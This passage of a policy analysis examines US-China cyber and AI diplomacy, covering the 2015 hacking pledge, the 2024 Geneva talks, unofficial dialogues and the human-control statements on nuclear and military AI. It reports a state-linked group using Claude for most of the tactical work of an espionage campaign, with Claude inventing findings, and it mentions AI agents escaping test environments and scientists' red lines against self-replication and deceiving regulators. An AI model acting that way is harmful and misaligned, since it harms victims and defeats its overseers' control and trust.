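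Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces is a plausible second cause of the decline. He was bringing military hacking under central command while his anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for their own ends, so officers who stole company secrets as a sideline had good reason to stop. The Strategic Support Force, which took over the army's cyber units, was created on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline. But Xi had begun to centralise control earlier, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new party group on internet security.

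Better concealment is the hardest explanation to test, because a well-hidden intrusion would be missing from FireEye's count. After a public report exposed one group's tools, FireEye saw the group switch to tools that were harder to detect, but it found no coordinated change across the groups. Some of the work may also have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors. In 2018 FireEye's investigators described a surge in attacks on cloud providers, telecoms companies and law firms, according to McClatchy. A hacker inside a cloud provider can reach its clients' data without attacking each client, so there are fewer break-ins to count.

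The agreement probably did little to start the decline but helped prolong it. It gave Xi a reason to restrain his agencies, and other governments copied it. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015, and the G20 endorsed the same rule a month later.

### The accusations return

According to Washington, the restraint did not last. In March 2018, in the investigation that opened Trump's first trade war, the US Trade Representative accused China of still supporting the hacking of American companies. That December the Justice Department indicted two men for a long hacking campaign that it said they had run with the Ministry of State Security. Officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. Beijing denied the charges.

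Some of the American evidence went beyond break-ins. McClatchy described a report that China's state-owned offshore oil company had formally asked Chinese intelligence services for information on American oil and gas firms and shale gas technology. Whenever those requests were made, a breach of the pledge would be very hard to prove without similar evidence, because investigators have to connect a theft to the business that wanted it. A security company examining a victim's computers would not normally find such a request.

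The talks had also faded by then. The Trump administration replaced the twice-yearly meetings with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. The agreement's failure is hard to separate from the wider trade dispute. Once Washington was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods for many reasons, Beijing had less cause to think that restraint in hacking would spare it punishment.

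The US now often accuses Chinese firms of hacking under contract. In August 2026 US authorities seized internet domains they linked to two hacking platforms run by a company in Nanjing. Its clients included China's civilian intelligence service and the army, according to Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA* ("Massive cyberattack in the USA"), a Romanian report based on Reuters. The Americans said the hackers had entered three Energy Department laboratories in 2024 and stolen data from defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. Some of these thefts were ordinary espionage, which the 2015 pledge allowed, and the American account does not show that any Chinese company profited from the others.

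In Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian denied the American accusation, saying it lacked evidence, and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing to disrupt it. China's Ministry of State Security had announced in October 2025 that it had solid evidence of that operation, and Lin said Washington had never responded. He also called for talks on an equal footing, which is close to what the two governments set up in 2015 and then let lapse.

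### Norms without limits on weapons

Obama and Xi also welcomed a July 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts that included Americans and Chinese. The report set out 11 voluntary norms. Among other things, states should not attack critical infrastructure or the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, and they should help one another when such incidents occur. These norms mostly cover different conduct from the 2015 pledge.

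| Conduct | 2015 pledge | UN norms |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing trade secrets for a country's own companies | Forbids it | No specific rule |
| Spying on another government | No rule | No specific rule |
| Hiding access in infrastructure for use in a war | No rule | No clear rule |
| Damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime | No rule | States should refrain |
| Building hacking tools for a country's own forces | No rule | No limit |

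The UN norms restrict conduct, not weapons, so they are not arms control in the strict sense. A numerical limit on hacking tools would hardly work, because anyone can copy them and security testers use many of the same programs as spies. Inspection could also make the tools useless, because many of the best ones exploit a flaw that the target does not know about, and a government that showed one to an inspector would risk seeing the flaw repaired. The 2015 pledge is even further from arms control, since it concerns who profits from spying and is more like a rule about fair trade.

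Governments have broken the norms without facing any set penalty. In December 2015, the same month the UN General Assembly called on states to follow them, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, although a Russian expert had helped write the norms. US agencies have also said that Chinese hackers hid in American power and water systems to prepare for a conflict. China says the NSA did much the same at the Chinese time service. Both operations would fall between spying and damage, so neither country could point to a clear breach of the norms.

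The experts also wrote that states should substantiate their accusations. This partly supports China's usual complaint that Washington presents charges without proof. American agencies are often reluctant to publish their evidence because doing so could show the hackers how they were caught, and no neutral body exists to examine it in confidence.

### An AI company as the witness

The dispute now includes hacking carried out with AI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude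 carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings.

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name any of the targets. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said that he was not familiar with the specifics and dismissed the accusation as groundless. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reported that some independent researchers disputed a separate claim, that the campaign's automation was unprecedented.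 That dispute is about how much the AI did, so resolving it would not establish who ordered the campaign.

Even if Anthropic is right about the culprit, the campaign may not have broken the 2015 pledge, which never covered spying on government agencies. The attacks on companies would break it only if Beijing meant to give Chinese firms a commercial advantage, and Anthropic's report does not show who was meant to receive the stolen data.

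FireEye studied break-ins largely from the victims' side, whereas Anthropic could see what the attackers asked its model to do. That is potentially better evidence, and an agreement on AI misuse could draw on it. But Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, and a hacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves no such record with its developer. China also has more reason to distrust Anthropic than FireEye. FireEye lost business when it reported less Chinese hacking, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has campaigned for tighter limits on chip sales to China. These interests are a reason to want someone else to check Anthropic's finding, though they do not make it false.

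Identifying a government behind an attack is also becoming harder. In 2016 FireEye judged who was behind an operation partly by its scale and sophistication, which suggested how many people and how much money it required. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because AI now lets criminals and lone activists run campaigns that once needed many skilled people. Other clues can still help, as when Anthropic linked one 2026 operation to Russian espionage partly through an operator's language and the choice of targets. But a government accused of hacking can now more plausibly blame private criminals, and a promise not to "knowingly support" them would be harder to enforce than in 2015.

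The same phrase also complicates the dispute over the copying of AI models. In September 2026 US agencies said that Chinese developers had distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026), and Beijing called the accusations unfounded. Knowing about distillation is less than supporting it, so even if the agencies are right, they have not described a breach of Xi's promise to Obama.

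## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the two years without official talks

The first official US-China talks on AI lasted one day. They grew out of a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that experts from the two governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The leaders also restored military contacts and promised to cooperate against illegal drugs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed a hotline for AI emergencies. The leaders did not set one up, and they authorised the talks without a schedule or a permanent body to continue them.

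Six months passed before officials met, and the two governments announced different agendas. The White House said the officials would discuss how each government understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. China's agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item allowed China to bring up American restrictions on its technology.

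### Seven hours in a hotel

On 14 May 2024, about nine officials each from the United States and China talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls on chip exports, also sent officials.

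Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. AI is now a formal portfolio of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, but Beijing's choice of the official who managed relations with the United States suggests it saw the talks mainly as part of the bilateral relationship. No arms control official led the American side either, and neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

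The governments published separate summaries the next day. The White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". It did not specify the misuse. In the Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, the ministry said both sides recognised that AI brought risks as well as opportunities. It wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI, and said China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for another meeting in its summary.

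Before the talks, the Americans told reporters that they did not expect concrete agreements or offers of cooperation, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The talks also came at a bad time. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that Washington was considering limits on Chinese access to the most advanced American AI models, and on the day of the meeting Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, including electric cars and semiconductors. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that such moves showed American hardliners were not going to change.

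### Did China send the wrong people?

Most accounts of what went wrong come from Americans. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and want both governments to pair senior officials with technical specialists in future talks.

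Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The newspaper does not name them or give their nationalities. Center, who attended, spoke on the record in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an interview with the American broadcaster NPR. He described the Chinese as professional and courteous, but said they had sought geopolitical advantage while the Americans took the leaders' instructions seriously.

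China's own summary confirms that its officials protested about the restrictions. An analysis in China-US Focus the following month said they had sought to reverse the tightening American limits on technology. The claim that China sent only diplomats has less support. Both governments' summaries list officials from China's science ministry, its industry ministry, its main economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes the country's rules for chatbots. Neither summary names those officials, so it is unclear whether the ministries sent engineers or staff who handle foreign visitors. Chhabra and Center also held policy posts, so the American team was technical only in that it brought specialists.

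MacCarthy and Schonander, who do not say that they attended, write that the meeting focused on military applications of AI. That detail is doubtful because neither official summary mentions military applications, though The Japan Times reported that nuclear war came up.

The published Chinese accounts of the same day differ from the American one. In Global Times, Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University described the protest as a responsible attempt to point out American conduct that was damaging cooperation. Neither he nor the ministry said that the Chinese delegation had dismissed the danger of losing control of AI, so that claim rests on the American account. The ministry did say that both sides recognised "risks", but a diplomat could accept that AI carries risks and still think runaway AI far-fetched.

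If it did so, there are at least two plausible reasons. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". He also said they found talk of loss of control abstract, because China was putting AI to work in factories and services and was less focused on building a machine that could match the full range of human abilities. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts the second explanation. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and thinks China is behind because it lacks compute, whatever it says about having a different strategy.

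Some in China still suspected a trap in 2026. While the two governments were planning to resume talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Some American statements make that warning easy to believe. In the interview in which he accused China of seeking advantage, Center also advised American negotiators to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI". A Chinese official who read that could reasonably wonder whether Washington would accept a safety limit that meant losing its lead.

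Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and was outside government in 2024, puts more of the blame on preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. The two governments' announcements before the meeting support his account. Better preparation might have produced a shared agenda, but it would not have removed the dispute over chips. The Chinese delegation wanted the United States to ease its chip controls, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States rejected a deal in 2024 to do so in return for Chinese commitments on safety.

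### Why there was no second round

At the time, a follow-up seemed likely. Geopolitechs predicted one because both governments had spoken well of the discussion. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the officials were mid-level and the ambitions low, but called the talks an important precedent and suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a future subject. Helen Toner of CSET said in SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China* that the real test would be whether the talks continued.

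US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, in Beijing in late August 2024. Both sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). China had suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over Taiwan only a month earlier, so it was apparently willing to treat AI differently. Alternatively, it may have agreed because a meeting without a date committed it to little.

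In *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China* (The American Presidency Project, 2024), Sullivan spoke only of "work towards another round". He also said he had explained Washington's technology restrictions at length and that the two sides had not agreed. Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, still called Geneva a good beginning a month later and saw common interests despite the rivalry.

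The Biden administration had less than five months left. It obtained a joint statement with China in November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but held no second round of the AI dialogue. US officials who expected a new president in January had little reason to settle a difficult agenda in the autumn, and Chinese officials could not know whether the next administration would want the talks.

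The Trump administration did not continue the dialogue at first. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to do so, but that its approach to AI was "far more laissez-faire" and it seemed uninterested. He is not a neutral witness to his successors' choices, and his account does not explain why there were no further talks in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. But other evidence supports his description of the new administration. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave formal talks with China almost no support. Many of them believed that the winner of the AI race would take everything, so they saw talks as a delay.

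The two-year gap should not be blamed entirely on Washington, because it is unclear how hard Beijing pressed for a date in 2025. The Biden administration held one poorly prepared meeting, and the Trump administration showed little interest until a new American AI model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. China had agreed in principle to a second round but had not committed to a date. Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

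Center told NPR that, over those two years, more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously and Chinese leaders have become a little more open in speaking about them. He also thinks China is more confident because it now has several capable models of its own. If he is right, a second meeting would start from a better position than the first, although a more confident China might also see less need to make concessions.

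### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

Scholars and former officials kept talking during the two years without official talks. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. American and Chinese participants also met in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks. Before leaving for that meeting, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop (2024) that such meetings allow a candour that may not be possible between governments.

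John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in its early years. By 2026, R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has served in the US government, was presenting the dialogue's work with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua at a UN conference in Geneva.

Edelman says that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every element of a problem, and that outside experts can do this slow work for them. One result is the parallel glossaries of AI terms. The participants can also explore possible overlaps between the two countries' policies while both governments keep what Edelman calls "total deniability", since no minister has proposed the ideas.

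Edelman claims only modest results. He says participants have learned where the two countries' worries overlap, above all on terrorists or criminals using AI for biological weapons or hacking. He also thinks it important that people in Beijing now say AI is moving faster than their government can keep up. Hass, who also takes part, says some rounds seem to achieve nothing and others bring a sudden advance. In their conversation, neither man named a policy that either government had adopted from the dialogue. Because the dialogue is deniable, that kind of influence is hard to trace, and outsiders have to take much of the benefit on trust.

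Some unofficial channels are close to governments. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which works closely with the Foreign Ministry, held a second AI meeting with an American group by video in August 2024. According to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), the Chinese participants included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, led the Americans. People with those careers can probably get a message to serving officials, but they may be less willing to depart from an official position.

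### The scientists' red lines

Chinese experts have joined foreign colleagues in calling for safety research and for policies to reduce AI risks, as The Diplomat (2024) noted soon after Geneva. The most specific of these joint appeals came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023, a month before Woodside. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Most participants are researchers, so they can discuss technical details that diplomats would struggle to follow.

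In March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, the scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement with five red lines, or things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Treaty negotiators would still have to settle much about each one.

| The scientists' red line | What a negotiator would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help | How much AI help in building a new model counts as self-improvement |
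| Acting to increase its own power and influence unduly | What makes an increase undue |
| Substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties | How much help is substantial when textbooks and search engines already give some |
| Carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large the loss must be, and who measures it |
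| Consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How a tester would catch a system that deceives testers |

The list directly covers loss of control, which the officials in Geneva apparently could not discuss at any length. It also shows that at least some senior Chinese scientists considered the subject a practical concern, whatever the Chinese delegation thought. But the scientists signed as individuals. None of them could order a company to stop training a model, and their statement gave nobody the power to decide whether a system had crossed a line.

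Events have since come close to the fourth line. Kimmel mentions AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Whether the damage was serious enough to count is debatable, and the statement provides no way to settle it. The scientists seem to have recognised this problem. In Venice in September 2024 they called for research on verification and for arrangements between states to prepare for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they were still asking governments to set verifiable red lines.

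### What unofficial talks can and cannot deliver

Unofficial talks tend to last. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through the disputes over Taiwan and the Chinese balloon, and through two years without an official round. Unofficial talks can also include the companies that build AI. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" talks generally exclude companies and civil society, which is awkward for a technology that private firms developed.

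Unofficial talks are a less reliable guide to what governments will accept. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two groups of experts to score 12 possible subjects for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5, both for their value and for the chance of real progress. One group had negotiated with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other took part in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both thought cooperation valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject.

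Kimmel does not give the size of either group, so the result is only suggestive. The negotiators may also be too pessimistic after spending years on talks that failed. But they know better than the scholars what happens when a proposal reaches a ministry that has to give something up. Scholars can agree that two countries should share the results of dangerous-capability tests without having to persuade a company to release them or an intelligence service to allow it.

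The Geneva talks are the clearest evidence of the limits of unofficial dialogue. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was in its fifth year, and the scientists had just published their red lines in Beijing. Even so, the two governments arrived with different agendas, and the Chinese delegation reportedly treated loss of control as a theoretical matter. Participants in unofficial talks can give officials a vocabulary and contacts, but they have no authority to offer to relax a chip control or open a laboratory to inspectors. In 2024, no official with that authority was prepared to bargain over either.

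## The statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

In Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without bargaining over chips or laboratories. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent described a much broader understanding, that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Both governments published the Lima commitment in writing, but the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is mainly an interview Bessent gave to an American television channel.

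### One sentence in Lima

Each government issued its own summary of the Lima meeting, and the two English versions contain the same phrase, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". People often call this commitment a joint statement, although there was no joint document.

The two governments' accounts differ on the rest of what was said about AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that military AI should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) omits both points, though it includes the praise for dialogue and the hope of promoting "AI for good for all". The Chinese-language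 report by Han and Yang (2024) of Xinhua also omits them, so translation does not explain the difference. Beijing may have rejected the wording, or accepted it in the meeting and chosen not to publish it. Either way, the nuclear sentence is the only one of these commitments that both governments have published.

Sullivan says that sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He attributes this partly to China's usual suspicion of American proposals and partly to Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look hard, but his account has some outside support. As a reporter reminded him in Lima, China had declined only weeks earlier to endorse a multilateral text from Seoul with similar language. Sullivan would not say what had changed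 Beijing's mind, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

Beijing also agreed despite ongoing disputes with Washington. It had suspended nuclear talks in July over Taiwan, and Xi complained in Lima about American export controls, which Sullivan said would stay. China therefore accepted the sentence without any visible concession in return. It may have valued the commitment for its own sake or thought it was giving up nothing by making it.

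Sullivan told the reporters that the agreement was a step in reducing nuclear risk, which he distinguished from arms control. He had no assurance that Trump's team would build on it. The three-way declaration in Shenzhen was a natural place to repeat the agreement and include Russia, but Trump, Xi and Putin did not. Russia may still have objected, though none of the three governments has given a reason.

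### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent, the US treasury secretary, leads for Washington on relations with China, which helps explain why he announced a military rule. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is Trump's term for AI). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

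These are three different rules. The first applies to every military decision. Taken literally, it would forbid the guns that warships in both navies already carry, which can track and shoot down an incoming missile without anyone pressing a button. The second applies only to major actions. The third applies only to launching a major operation, so a commander could satisfy it by ordering an attack and leaving the rest to machines. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have intended these differences, but there is no agreed text to show which version the leaders had in mind.

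The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention military use, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view. Elsewhere it records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", so it distinguishes between what Xi urged and what the two men agreed. Xi had also called for human control of AI at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's account of that visit. His words in Shenzhen are therefore weak evidence of a new commitment.

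Beijing would probably have found it easy to agree to what Bessent described. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, urged the UN Security Council to keep AI under human control and prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Xi may have told Trump much the same thing, and Bessent may have reported it as an agreement.

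Trump's remarks allow that reading. He told the American network NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on the technology were good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to Zhang (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* ("Trump: discussed AI with President Xi, both agree that some limits are good"). The next day he told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump promised future work on AI in general, whereas Bessent described a military rule that the leaders had already agreed on.

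The American and Chinese governments had an opportunity to put the military AI understanding in writing. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, the American, Russian and Chinese governments published nearly identical versions of their declaration on nuclear war and other matters. VOA found no mention of the AI understanding in any of the written statements from the talks. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) notes that The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, asked the White House for more about the understanding and had received no answer by publication.

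In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan suggested that Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the US keeps its technological advantage. He was commenting on Trump's guardrails, and his remark does not confirm Bessent's rule. It is unclear whether Beijing has since confirmed the rule, publicly or privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them another chance to put the rule in writing.

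### What counts as human control

Even if both leaders meant exactly what Bessent said, the two commitments would leave many uses of military AI untouched.

| Situation | Lima sentence, 2024 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine fires a nuclear missile without a human order | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| A leader orders a nuclear strike because an AI system wrongly reports an attack | Allows it | Allows it |
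| An officer approves a machine's list of targets without checking it | No rule, unless the weapons are nuclear | Probably allows it |
| A commander launches drones that then choose their own targets | No rule, unless the weapons are nuclear | Depends on which of his three wordings applies |
| Software shuts down an enemy's power grid on its own initiative | No rule | Forbids it if a cyberattack can be a "major" action |

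"Major" could refer to the number of troops, the number of deaths or the risk of escalation, which do not always go together. If one uncrewed aircraft shot down another over the Taiwan Strait, nobody would die and most officers would not call it a major operation, but it could still start a war.

The word "involved" is at least as loose. Engineers distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each action, and a person "on the loop", who watches the machine and can stop it. Someone who wrote the machine's orders a week earlier is also involved in some sense. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. An American officer could follow that directive and believe he was keeping to Bessent's rule, even if his Chinese counterpart applied a different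 standard. Jiang wants a shared definition for this reason.

The Lima sentence is clearer, because the decision to use a nuclear weapon is a distinct event and few people are authorized to make it. But it does not cover the information a leader relies on. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. An AI system that merged the satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence warning might have hidden both clues from him. If a leader had then ordered retaliation because of the machine's mistake, the decision would still have been under human control.

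Short decision times make this worse. The United States has long had the option of launching its missiles before incoming ones land, and the Pentagon reports that China is working towards the same ability. A leader might then have only minutes to question a warning. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review partly addressed this by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as those critical to carrying it out. The sentence that Washington agreed with Beijing in 2024 left out the actions that inform the decision.

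Commanders in conventional war may face a similar difficulty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machine recommendations. He expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider. He concedes that few concrete scenarios yet exist of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and wants experts to work them out in advance.

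People were involved throughout the reported near miss over a Chinese ship in the Middle East, but the important step was checking the AI-assisted report. A rule that only requires a human to be present would not guarantee that anyone makes such a check.

### What the two armed forces are building

The US and Chinese armed forces are both investing in speed that leaves less time for checking. On 30 September 2026, less than a week after Xi's visit to the White House, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The command follows Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers.

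The new command would not necessarily break Bessent's rule. A human could order each operation and let the drones carry it out, which would satisfy at least his third wording. If the United States can build a command for autonomous warfare without clearly breaching the understanding, the understanding does little to restrain it.

Some in Congress want firmer domestic rules. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI and to protect soldiers' own skills. Those skills matter because an officer who has stopped practising how to assess a target himself will be less able to tell when the AI is wrong. Congress has not passed either bill.

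China's programmes are harder to describe because its armed forces publish less about them. Liao says the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and the army paraded uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones through Beijing in September 2025. None of this shows how much authority Chinese commanders would give a machine, for example over when to fire.

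Anyone trying to verify either commitment would face the same problem. An inspector could count drones, but after the inspector left, an army could use a software update to remove the step that requires human approval. Monitoring the decisions themselves would require access to command systems, which are among each side's most closely guarded secrets. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. In a crisis, they would have to ask each other what had happened, and one side might use the channel to ask whether a drone attack was ordered or resulted from a malfunction, but the other would have good reason to say it was a malfunction in either case.

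### A cheap promise or a first rule

Sceptics can fairly say that both governments would have kept the Lima promise anyway. Sullivan said that day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, and later wrote that it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favour. Xi has spent more than a decade tightening his hold on the armed forces, and he is unlikely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without him. The promise took no weapon out of service, whereas a limit on training frontier models or a right to inspect laboratories would require China to give something up. China's acceptance of the promise is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to either.

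Others saw much more in the agreement. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it "a big victory" for Biden. Sullivan argued that the lasting danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on basically anything in those fields. He valued the sentence because the two governments had managed to agree on it at all and could now try something harder.

The long negotiation supports Sullivan only in part. It suggests that Beijing made a diplomatic concession by moving slightly away from Moscow and accepting an American idea. But there is no sign that it made a military concession, which a stricter limit would require. The sceptics therefore seem right that the Lima statement is a poor template for limits on AI capabilities.

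Critics are too quick to call the statement on human control worthless. A government that expects its rival to automate nuclear launches has a reason to shorten its own launch procedures, and a credible promise of human control weakens that reason. The statement may also help officers and officials in each government who oppose automating part of the nuclear command chain, because they can cite words their own president endorsed.

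That last benefit depends on a published text. A Chinese officer can cite the Lima sentence from his own foreign ministry's website, but he would be unwise to base an objection on what an American treasury secretary told CNBC. Between Lima and Shenzhen the subject widened from nuclear launches to all major military operations, which is the progress Sullivan hoped for, but the broader rule rests on one side's recollection rather than on matching published sentences. A short text that reserved a few decisions for humans, as Sisson proposes for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, would cover far less than Bessent's rule, but both armed forces could recognise a breach of it.

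## Multilateral talks on military AI and global AI rules

Governments vote publicly on AI resolutions at the United Nations, so China's position is easier to trace there than in Xi's talks with Trump in Shenzhen. China has usually backed general principles and abstained when other states wanted to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for most of these resolutions under Biden and has voted against them under Trump.

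### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Since 2014, states have discussed them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs.

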